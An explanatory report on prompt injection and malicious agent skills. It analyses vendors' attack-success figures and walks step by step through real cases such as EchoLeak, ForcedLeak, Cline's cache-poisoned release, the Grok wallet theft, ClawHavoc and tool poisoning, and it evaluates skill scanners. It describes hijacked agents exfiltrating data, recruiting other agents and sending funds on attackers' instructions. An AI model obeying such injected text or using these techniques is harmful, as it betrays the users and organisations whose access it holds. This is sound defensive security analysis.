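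In the new Shade coding test of Fable 5.1, a filter for cyberattack requests diverted about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none came from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, although the filter may have diverted the more dangerous requests. Users get the combined system, so the relevant figure for them is the 57%, or 13% with the probes on.

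In the browser test, Anthropic made sure that the model always encountered the attack, which rules out the kind of accidental resistance found in ClawsBench. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, which adds the probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. But the attacks were a fixed set that their creators had developed against an earlier model without these defences.

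OpenAI tested its models internally with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so part of the improvement may be resistance to GPT-Red's attacks in particular. On Gray Swan's external benchmark, the attack success rate over 15 tries fell proportionally less, from 27.0% to 8.5%.

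TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on Sol. The rate for indirect attacks was about 75 times higher.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November, so the figures for Fable 5.1 are one release old.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

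An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the tries are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For Opus 4.5 in the competition, $p$ was 0.5%. A hundred independent tries at that rate give

$$1-0.995^{100}\approx 39\%,$$

and 139 tries give slightly better than even odds. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, eight tries are enough for even odds.

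Real tries are not independent, partly because some targets are harder than others. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Suppose, as a simplification, that those 13 were equally vulnerable and the other 24 were immune. To produce an average of 0.5%, each try in a vulnerable scenario must succeed about 1.42% of the time. An attacker who makes 100 tries in one scenario chosen at random then succeeds at least once with probability

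$$\frac{13}{37}\left(1-(1-0.0142)^{100}\right)\approx 27\%.$$

This is well below 39%, and no number of tries could raise it above 35%. In general, if $p$ differs between targets but stays constant from try to try, the true chance of at least one success is also lower than the simple formula implies. This is because the chance that all $k$ tries fail, $(1-p)^k$, is convex in $p$, so its average over the targets is at least as large as its value at the average $p$.

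In Anthropic's tests, repeated injection attempts did not succeed independently of one another. VentureBeat reports figures from the company's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached that level by the eighth. In a newer test of screen use, attacks on Opus 5 with extended reasoning succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, all in the same one of 14 scenarios. Five independent successes would have fallen in about four different scenarios on average.

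An attacker who studies each failure can make the next try more likely to succeed, so a first-try rate can understate what a patient attacker will achieve. In the competition, successes against several models came faster after some thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. A defender can also make later tries less likely to succeed by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages. The formula therefore likely overestimates the chance of success for an attacker who repeats the same text against the same target, and may underestimate it for one who adapts without being noticed.

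Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes. At an average success rate of 0.5%, the attacker would expect to hijack five agents, whether or not the attempts are independent. But the agents may all run the same model, so they are likely to fail on the same emails. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked at least half the time. If one email in a hundred worked half the time and the other 99 never did, the average would still be 0.5%, but the sender of the working email would hijack about 500 of the thousand agents.

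## How a hijacked agent leaks data or misuses its access

An attacker who has hijacked an agent usually can't see the user's screen or log in to the user's accounts. To steal data, the attacker needs the agent to put it somewhere they can read it. These are the usual routes:

| Route | What the user sees | What the logs contain |
|---|---|---|
| Image or link in the agent's answer | A normal answer, perhaps with a broken image | No outgoing tool call. The web address is in the text of the answer, and the request for the image is in the browser's network traffic |
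| Web request by the agent | Often nothing, or a notice that the agent is looking something up | A call to the fetching tool, with the stolen data in the web address |
| Email or chat message | Nothing, unless the user checks the sent messages | A call to the sending tool, with the recipient and the text, under the user's account |
| Text written where the attacker can read it | Nothing, unless the user opens the page, ticket or code change | An ordinary edit under the user's account |
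| Second agent with wider rights | The first agent's answer, which may not mention the second agent | A request from one agent to the other, then the second agent's own tool calls |

A hijacked agent can leak data through an image without calling a tool. Chat assistants usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for links, headings and images. To display an image, the user's browser requests it from the web address in the answer. Whoever runs the server at that address can read the whole address in the server's log, including any data the agent put in it, even if no image exists there. A link can leak data the same way, but only if the user clicks it. Researchers call an attack that needs no click "zero-click", although the victim may still have to ask the agent something.

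An agent that can open web pages can itself make the web request that leaks data. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack on Atlassian's agent Rovo that bypassed an organisation's controls on web searches. The attack sent the victim's tickets and internal documents to the attacker's logs.

A hijacked agent can leak data by writing it anywhere the attacker can read it. In Willison's GitHub example that place was public, but it could also be a support ticket the attacker opened. A second agent is useful to the attacker when it has a tool or permission that the first one lacks. The data then leaves by one of the other routes.

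Many of these records exist only if the operator keeps them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) say investigators need activity logs and information about an agent's tools. They note that public incident databases usually leave out the agent's reasoning, which could help explain why an injection worked.

### EchoLeak: one email to a Copilot user

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. Outsiders can't use it, but they can send email to someone who does. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, now part of the security company Cato, found a way to steal data from it with a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

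1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like instructions for the recipient and never mentions Copilot or AI, so Microsoft's injection classifier lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves related material, including part of the email.
3. The model follows the instructions in the email, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and adds it to a web address.
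4. The model puts this address in its answer as the source of an image. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter missed a standard variant of Markdown in which the address is on a separate line.
5. The browser tries to load the image. Copilot's page has a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server isn't on it. But the list includes a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any web address it receives. The image address therefore points to Teams, which passes the request and the stolen data on to the attacker.

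The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask, so the email has to seem relevant to many questions. Search systems of this kind often convert each passage into a point in an abstract space, where passages with similar meanings lie close together, and retrieve the passages nearest to the question. They may also split a long email into several passages. Aim Labs considered adding random characters to copies of the instructions to scatter them across this space. In a test with one of OpenAI's text encoders, such changes could move a passage further from the original than "Greeting card messages" is from "Exploring philosophy of science".

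Aim Labs didn't know which encoder Copilot used, so it wrote a long email with sections presented as guides to onboarding, HR questions, leave and other topics, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, although Ravia gives no success rate.

The email also asked the recipient never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public information, that the leak would have looked to the victim like a broken link or image. The attacker's server log would have contained the stolen data in a request from Microsoft's servers or the victim's IP address. The company's network logs would have shown the browser sending a request to a Microsoft domain.

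The attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files or messages Copilot had retrieved. It worked on a production system, but only as a demonstration, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection being weaponised to steal data from a production system, though researchers had been demonstrating data theft from other AI products since 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or tightly limited what the attacker could steal.

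Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June as CVE-2025-32711. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the overlooked format from outside content. In their theoretical comparison of defences, strict limits on which addresses the page can load would stop a zero-click leak, but labelling outside text for the model would not. EchoLeak got past such a limit, so the list of approved sites must also exclude any service that forwards requests elsewhere.

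On 5 December 2026, after the fix, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar zero-click methods of attacking Copilot, collectively named ReLeak.

### ForcedLeak: a web form and an expired domain

Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar weakness that could be exploited through a web form instead of an email. Companies use Salesforce to keep records of customers and leads (potential customers), and its Web-to-Lead feature lets website visitors create a lead by filling in a form. The security company Noma Labs discovered the weakness in July 2025, and Nytro (2025) reposted its disclosure in *ForcedLeak*.

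The form's description field holds 42,000 characters, while the name, company and email fields hold at most 80 each. Noma put a list of questions in the description field: how many leads the company had, what colour red and yellow make, and what the leads' email addresses were. The list ended with a request for a preview image whose web address contained the leads' email addresses. An employee then asked Agentforce to check the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. Agentforce had access to the company's lead records, so it looked up the email addresses and included the image with them in its web address.

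Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the request for the image. But one of the approved domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. The browser then sent the email addresses to a server that Noma controlled.

The employee had asked the agent to answer the lead's questions, which made the attack easier because the agent had some reason to treat those questions as part of its job. Noma calls this a standard business request, which is plausible for a sales team, but the disclosure doesn't show whether asking for a simple summary would have had the same result.

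Salesforce has since recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside a trusted list. Noma's attack was a demonstration, and its disclosure describes only potential harm to companies.

### ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find each other and share work when one can't complete a task alone. AppOmni, a company that sells monitoring for such platforms, published a test in which its researcher Aaron Costello used this feature to steal the contents of a ticket.

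Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents for an administrator. One categorises and summarises tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. He also created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he opened a ticket and put instructions in its description. He wrote that an agent could finish its task only by copying the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and that it could look for other agents if it couldn't do this itself.

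When the administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, ServiceNow's software found the second agent and gave it the work. The second agent copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it.

ServiceNow's permissions worked as designed and kept the attacker from opening the restricted ticket. But Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever started the interaction, in this case an administrator who could open it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Costello also used more complex instructions to get agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role. On a system with outgoing mail, he could also email records to an outside address.

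Costello's attack was a demonstration, which he reported to ServiceNow. The company confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as saying that it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. By default, agents that an administrator publishes to the same channel join the same team and can find each other, often without the administrator realising.

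Customers therefore have to make the change themselves. AppOmni recommends putting agents with different jobs on separate teams and requiring a person's approval before agents use powerful tools. The attack works only if the tools run without supervision, so requiring approval gives the administrator a chance to stop it.

### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

In February 2026, someone published an altered version of the coding agent Cline, probably with credentials stolen through a prompt injection. Cline is open source and had reached five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers had added a Claude-based agent to sort new issues on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

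The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, explained how an attacker could get from there to Cline's releases:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message. According to the title, the agent must install a helper package before it continues.
2. The program pastes the title into Claude's prompt, and Claude runs the installation command. The package seems to come from Cline's own project but contains the attacker's code. An installation script runs immediately, so the model has no chance to inspect it.
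3. The script fills the project's cache, where GitHub stores files for reuse between automated jobs, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the script puts altered files in their place.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, another job builds the nightly test version of Cline. It loads the altered files, and the attacker's code steals the credentials that the job uses for publishing.
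5. The attacker publishes a new version of Cline. Credentials for the nightly version work for regular releases too.

Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the attacker's code in every attempt. The tool call in the trace contained only an installation command and a harmless description of it. An investigator would have had to examine the package itself to find out what the script did.

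The issue agent could read but not change the code, and it could write in issues. The only secret it could access directly was an Anthropic API key. The failure was that a job anyone could trigger shared a cache with a job that held publishing credentials.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no useful reply, so he published it on 9 February. Cline's *Post-mortem* confirms the flaw and says the company removed the issue agent within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the catalogue from which developers install its command-line version. It missed the exposed token because the management page it checked listed no active tokens. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials. He forwarded the message, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

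On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The release, which was available for about eight hours, added only a script that installed OpenClaw, the personal agent, on the user's computer. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which isn't necessarily the number of computers affected. Cline says that nobody accessed user data and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. The harm was therefore small, mainly because the attacker chose not to include malware.

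The unauthorised release is well established, but how the attacker got the token is less certain. Injection is the most likely explanation. Khan found that nightly builds had failed from 31 January to 3 February with an error typical of a cache-poisoning tool he had released. This suggests someone had tampered with the cache, but he couldn't tell whether they had got in through the issue agent. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft, with high confidence, to a GitHub user who found Khan's public test repository and injected instructions through issue titles on 27 January. Cline's post-mortem describes the injection only as something an attacker could have done.

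Cline no longer uses an AI agent to sort issues, and its publishing jobs no longer use the cache. It also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that links each release to a particular build, and it now tests whether old credentials have stopped working.

### Grok: a translation that moved money

The attack on Grok's cryptocurrency wallet on 4 May 2026 stole money without needing any private data. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts in public on the social network X. Another company, Bankr, runs an agent called Bankrbot that makes cryptocurrency transactions when X users request them in posts. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft as follows:

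1. The attacker made sure that Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which gave it wider transfer rights. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the token was a gift from the attacker.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok translated it in a public reply. The plain English text was a request for Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker's wallet.
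4. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB.

The attacker's post is no longer available, so its exact wording is unknown. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* qualifies most of its account with "reportedly". But the transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, and Bankr confirmed that a prompt injection caused it.

The attacker stole tokens worth an estimated $150,000 to $200,000 at the time and quickly sold them. Bankr's developer said 80% of the funds had been returned. A group representing DRB holders disputed Bankr's account, saying the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details. The remaining 20% was still in dispute when BeInCrypto published its article.

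Grok may have only translated a message for the person who asked. The more serious mistake was that Bankrbot treated anything Grok posted as a decision by the wallet's owner. Nobody at xAI managed the wallet, so anyone who could get Grok to post a suitable sentence could spend the money in it.

Bankr already knew about this danger. Bankless reports that in March 2025 a user prompted Grok to hand over about 4 ETH in trading fees, and Bankr then made its agent ignore Grok. Bankr left this block out when it later rewrote the agent. After the theft in May, it added a stronger block and pointed wallet owners to optional controls, such as a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X.

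### Why access control found nothing wrong

Access control checks whether an account is allowed to perform an action, and in these attacks it usually was. Copilot was allowed to read the employee's files, and the browser was allowed to load images from Teams. The ServiceNow administrator was allowed to read one ticket and edit the other. Bankrbot received its order from the account that controlled the wallet. The Cline release is a partial exception, since whoever published it had no right to the token, but the token was genuine and npm accepted it.

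Ravia calls the underlying problem in EchoLeak an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The model becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own access on someone else's behalf. An ordinary permission check looks only at the model's access, so it can't detect that someone else chose the files.

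Some of the other safeguards looked for attacks, but only in particular forms. Microsoft's classifier missed instructions that seemed to be written for a human, and its link filter missed links written in another format. Salesforce's list of approved domains did not account for who owned them. Each check was reasonable, but none determined whether the user wanted the data sent out.

Tighter permissions still limit the damage. The issue agent couldn't change Cline's source code, for example. CryptoSlate argues that code outside the model should enforce spending limits and a list of approved recipients, either of which could have reduced or stopped the loss from Grok's wallet. But such limits also restrict the owner, and an attacker can still misuse any action the limits allow.

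David C relays the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. This rule would have stopped more of these attacks, because the outsider who emailed a Copilot user could not read the company's files, and Costello's low-privilege user could not open the restricted ticket. But it would also prevent Copilot from using internal files to answer a customer's email, which is one reason to connect it to both email and files.

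## Malicious skills and tool servers

An attacker can hijack an agent more easily by publishing a malicious skill or MCP server than by injecting text from outside, because the user installs the attacker's text and the agent is supposed to follow it. An outsider has to get text in front of the agent and then hope the model treats it as an instruction.

### Why a skill is a stronger position than a web page

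A skill is a folder. Its one required file, SKILL.md, opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe what happens after installation:

1. When the agent starts, its program puts the name and description of every installed skill in the top-ranked system prompt.
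2. When the user asks for something, the model decides from the descriptions which skills are relevant and reads their full instructions.
3. If the instructions refer to other files, the model reads those too. If they call for a script, the program runs it and shows the model only the output.

The author of a skill writes both the text that determines when the agent uses it and the instructions the agent then follows. Because a skill consists of instructions, a command in one doesn't look out of place, as it would on a web page the user only wanted summarized. Training a model to distrust instructions in outside content therefore helps little here. But models differ in what they do when a skill conflicts with the user's request.

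The scripts are a separate danger because the model never sees their code and so has no chance to refuse harmful actions in it. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato demonstrated this with a skill presented as a GIF maker. Its script downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware, which encrypted the user's files while the agent received normal output.

What a script can access depends on the program that runs it. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's API but with the user's full rights in Claude Code, unless the user turns on its isolation modes. Authors can list the tools a skill needs, but the standard doesn't require programs to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list, but Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

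Once a user approves a skill, the approval covers every later session. It is tied to the skill's name, not the contents of its files, so an author can rewrite the skill without losing the approval. A skill can also write instructions to files such as CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at startup as standing guidance, so they remain in effect after the skill is removed.

### Poisoned descriptions and changed tools

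An MCP server supplies the tool descriptions that go into the prompt. In tool poisoning, the server's author puts harmful instructions in one of these descriptions.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack hidden in the description of a tool that added two numbers. The description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and pass it to the tool in an extra argument called "sidenote". The user received the correct sum while the server received the key. Because the description enters the prompt as soon as the user connects the server, it can also change how the agent uses tools from other, legitimate servers, even if the agent never calls the poisoned tool.

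An author can also wait until users rely on a tool and then change it, a "rug pull" attack mentioned in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). MCP has some protections that skills lack. Its tools take defined arguments, and the user's program may ask for confirmation before each call. If the program showed every argument in full, the user could see an SSH key being passed to a tool that is only supposed to add numbers.

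Neither protection would have helped against postmark-mcp, a server for sending mail through the email service Postmark. Someone unconnected with Postmark published it on npm, the catalogue that also carried Cline. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that fifteen versions had worked as advertised, but that the next, 1.0.16, added a line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled.

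The model called the right tool with the right recipient and text, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. This attack involved no prompt injection, and a trace of the agent's work would have shown an ordinary email.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, with almost no security review. The earliest malicious skill recorded in Antiy's *ClawHavoc* appeared on 27 January, and mass uploads followed on 31 January. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

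According to The Hacker News (2026), Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov had audited the marketplace with the help of an OpenClaw agent called Alex. Of the 341 malicious skills they found, 335 used a fake prerequisite. Antiy, a Chinese antivirus company, describes how the trick worked:

1. The attacker published a skill with a useful-sounding name, such as solana-wallet-tracker or youtube-summarize-pro. Its documentation ran to 500–700 lines, probably written by AI, and most of it looked legitimate.
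2. A section headed "Prerequisites" or "Setup" said the skill needed a helper program.
3. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, along with the password. The encryption kept GitHub's scanners and the user's antivirus software from looking inside. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which fetched a program from the attacker's server.
4. The victim ran the helper, which was malware.

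On Macs the malware was usually Atomic Stealer. It displayed a fake request for the system password, then collected saved browser passwords, cookies, the system keychain, Telegram chats, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them off in a compressed file. Other skills contained the malicious code themselves. A cryptocurrency tool opened a connection that let the attacker run commands. A weather assistant fetched the weather but also sent the attacker a file containing the user's keys for paid AI services.

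The fake prerequisite can work on a person as well as on an agent that follows setup instructions. Antiy thinks technically skilled users were especially exposed, since they are wary of email attachments but used to installing extra components to make AI tools run.

Attackers lost almost nothing when an upload failed. They also inflated download counts and ratings, according to Li and colleagues, so users could not rely on the main sign of quality they had. After the disclosure, OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, added a reporting button, and ClawHub began hiding any skill that three different users reported. When Antiy published its analysis on 5 February, 60 packages from one publisher were still available. They had 14,285 recorded downloads, but this figure does not show how many computers were infected.

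### Reconciling the counts

Reports of the campaign give very different totals. Koi (2026) later updated its own figure, and Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, made a separate count for the security company Snyk. With Koc and colleagues' later snapshot, the figures for ClawHub in 2026 are:

| Date | Source | Malicious | Skills examined | What the source counted |
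|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | 2,857 | Malicious skills in an audit of the marketplace |
| 3 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 | 3,984 | Skills confirmed by hand, each counted once regardless of versions |
| 5 February | Antiy | 1,184 | ClawHub's whole history | Malicious packages, including those already removed |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | Over 10,700 | Running total as the marketplace grew |
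| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 206 | 67,453 | Current skills that ClawHub's automated review called malicious |

Koi's count of malicious skills on ClawHub rose from 341 to 824 in two weeks, but their share of the marketplace fell from 12% to about 8%. Antiy had published a higher count, 1,184, eleven days before Koi reached 824. Antiy's figure covers all malicious packages that had ever appeared on ClawHub and may include several versions of the same skill, so it can't be combined with Koi's counts to show growth.

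The figure of 76 is low because the Snyk team didn't have time to check every skill its tools had flagged. Those tools found at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%. That is close to Koi's 12%, but a skill can have a critical problem without being malicious.

Antiy attributes 677 malicious skills to the largest publisher, an account called hightower6eu, including 354 uploaded on 31 January. Those 354 alone are more than Koi found in the whole marketplace, so Koi's audit probably missed some of them, or else Antiy counted some skills more than once. Either way, a few accounts published most of the malicious skills, with the two largest responsible for 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy counted.

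### The study of 98,380 skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for malicious skills outside ClawHub and ran the suspicious ones to see what they did. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two catalogues that index skills in public GitHub repositories, and narrowed them down as follows:

1. Written rules searched the code and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading stored credentials or hiding text in invisible characters. A language model also read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
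2. The researchers ran each candidate several times in an isolated container, with a limit of 60 seconds. The container held decoy credentials, fake API and SSH keys that served no purpose except to be stolen. If a decoy turned up in outgoing traffic, the skill had taken it. In all, 762 candidates did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and called a skill malicious only if both judged the abuse deliberate. They confirmed 157.

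Most of the 605 rejected skills were legitimate tools, such as password managers and security testing programs. The two catalogues have since removed or delisted all 157 malicious skills.

Liu and colleagues found 632 flaws in these skills, counting each use of an attack technique as a flaw. SKILL.md contained 84.2% of the flaws and scripts only 8.5%, so a scanner that checks only script files would miss most of them. The flaws in SKILL.md are not all prompt injections, because the file can also contain commands for the agent to run. Techniques that work on the model through language made up 33.1% of all flaws. The most common single technique was downloading a script and running it.

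One actor published 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, but all shared 26 identical lines. The text included the assurance "Your credentials, your choice", while the setup command installed a script from the attacker's server. Comparing new skills with known ones would be an easy way to catch this campaign. Because the campaign is so large, many of the study's percentages mainly describe one actor's template.

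The study divides most of the malicious skills into two types. Data thieves, of which there were 110, download and run outside code but don't try to override the agent's other instructions. The 16 agent hijackers do the reverse. Another 8 skills do both, and 23 do neither. Liu and colleagues measure how the two techniques go together with an odds ratio, which multiplies the number of skills with both by the number with neither, and divides by the product of the other two groups:

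$$\frac{8\times 23}{110\times 16}\approx 0.1$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the techniques were unrelated, so 0.1 suggests that attackers tend to choose one or the other. But much of this effect comes from the brand impersonator. If all 85 of that actor's skills are data thieves, leaving them out raises the ratio to about 0.46.

The type names describe a skill's method better than its aim. One agent hijacker, Email Skill, contained instructions to blind-copy emails to the attacker without asking or telling the user. Its effect was much the same as postmark-mcp's, but its author wrote it in plain English. Another hijacker contained instructions forbidding the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions.

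Some attacks would be hard to spot even for someone who read the file. A copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations differed from the original by three added lines out of 487. Those lines were instructions for the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

### Why 0.16% and 12% can both be right

The 157 confirmed skills are 0.16% of those that Liu and colleagues collected, while Koi found that 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious. The standard of proof explains part of the difference. Liu and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, and when they rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, they found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that rate holds for all the unconfirmed candidates, the true total is about 235 skills, or 0.24%. Most of the other rechecked candidates contained triggers that had not fired within the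 time limit, so their purpose remains uncertain. Even if all 4,287 candidates were malicious, the share would be 4.4%.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they sampled different places at different times. In January, Liu and colleagues crawled catalogues of skills from all over GitHub. Koi reported on ClawHub, then a small marketplace with open uploads, the day after attackers had added hundreds of skills at once. By the end of May, ClawHub had grown to over 67,000 skills and was screening them, and it classified 0.3% as malicious in its own review.

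People don't choose skills at random, so neither percentage is a user's chance of installing malware. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, another large marketplace. A later campaign showed that popularity offered less protection there by July.

### Mostly old malware in a new package

For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, recovering deleted ones from the history of their code repositories. Of these, 607 used a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81%. Once installed, the skills mostly behaved like malicious software packages, delivering malware, stealing credentials or copying files.

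Malicious skills introduce a new way for malicious code to run. A malicious software package typically runs when someone installs it or a program loads it, whereas a malicious skill can run later, while the agent is working on a task. At that point, reading credentials looks like part of logging in, and running an unknown program looks like part of setup.

Only 12 of the 703 skills, or 1.7%, attacked the agent in ways that have no counterpart in ordinary packages. One of them, project-init, added an entry to Claude Code's settings that fetched and ran the attacker's code at the start of every session, even if the user never used the skill again. Two others rewrote the agent's description of its own purpose and told the agent to collect other agents' system prompts.

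The true share of new attacks may be higher, because Guo and colleagues started from published reports and then looked for more skills by the same accounts. This method favours large, known campaigns over attacks nobody had noticed. The definition of prompt injection also affects the results. Guo and colleagues found almost none, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Snyk found it in 91% of their 76 malicious skills. The Snyk definition covers any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, which could include a request to install a fake helper.

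Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two malicious skills on ClawHub that were unusual because they needed no conventional malware. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to fetch a list of products from the publisher's site before answering, then recommend them through links that paid the publisher. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the publisher could buy first at the lowest price.

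### Screening before installation

There are now too many skills to realistically review each one by hand. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* reports over a million on skills.sh alone. Marketplaces and security companies use three automated methods instead.

Static rules search the files for known warning signs, such as an encoded command or a request for a password file. They are fast and cheap to run, but they don't show whether a backup tool has a good reason to read the user's files. In model review, a language model compares a skill's stated purpose with what its instructions and code would make the agent do. This catches attacks written in ordinary prose, but it also flags many legitimate skills that install software or handle credentials. Sandbox runs, like those in Liu and colleagues' study, test what the skill actually does. They are slower, and a skill that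 waits for a particular date or command may do nothing harmful during the test.

Hou and Yang (2026), in *SkillSieve*, measured what happens when static rules and model review are combined. They used 55 malicious and 335 harmless skills:

| Screening | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SkillScan, an existing static scanner | 100% | 91.6% |
| SkillSieve's static rules | 100% | 31.6% |
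| Static rules, then model review | 100% | 8.4% |
| Static rules, model review, then a jury of three models | 94.5% | 1.5% |

SkillScan caught every malicious skill largely by flagging almost every skill. In SkillSieve, a model answers four questions about each skill that its rules flag as suspicious, such as whether the skill's permissions fit its purpose. Three other models then vote on the riskiest cases and debate them if they disagree. This jury removed 23 of the last 28 false alarms but missed three malicious skills. The rules alone cleared about 86% of a ClawHub archive of 49,592 skills, so the expensive models had to read only the rest.

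A false positive rate of 1.5% sounds low, but most skills are harmless. Suppose that ClawHub's 67,453 skills in May included exactly the 206 that its own review called malicious. At SkillSieve's rates, the full system would catch about 195 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The share of flagged skills that were really malicious would be

$$\frac{195}{195+1000}\approx 16\%,$$

compared with 91% in the test, where one skill in seven was malicious. A marketplace could reasonably hold the flagged skills for a person to check, but blocking them all would mostly punish honest authors.

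### What different scanners miss

Guo and colleagues tested scanners on a larger set of skills. Besides the 703 real malicious skills, it contained over 3,200 that a language model had written to cover a wider range of attacks, all checked by running them. The 4,000 harmless skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. The table shows four of the twelve configurations they tested. AI-Infra-Guard, Cisco's scanner and Sentry's scanner all use language models, while VirusTotal mainly combines the results of many antivirus engines.

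| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Real malware delivery caught | Real credential theft caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.3% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 72.9% | 60.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco, with model | 92.7% | 100% | 72.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry, with model | 98.4% | 97.0% | 81.8% | 23.4% |

VirusTotal is very good at recognising the malware that fake prerequisites deliver, but poor at detecting nearly everything else. It caught 87.9% of the real malicious skills because that kind of attack dominates the real sample, but only 21.6% of the full set. A marketplace that judged VirusTotal by last winter's attacks would badly overrate it if attackers changed their methods. The credential theft figures are based on only 33 skills, so the differences among the three model-based scanners in that category are uncertain.

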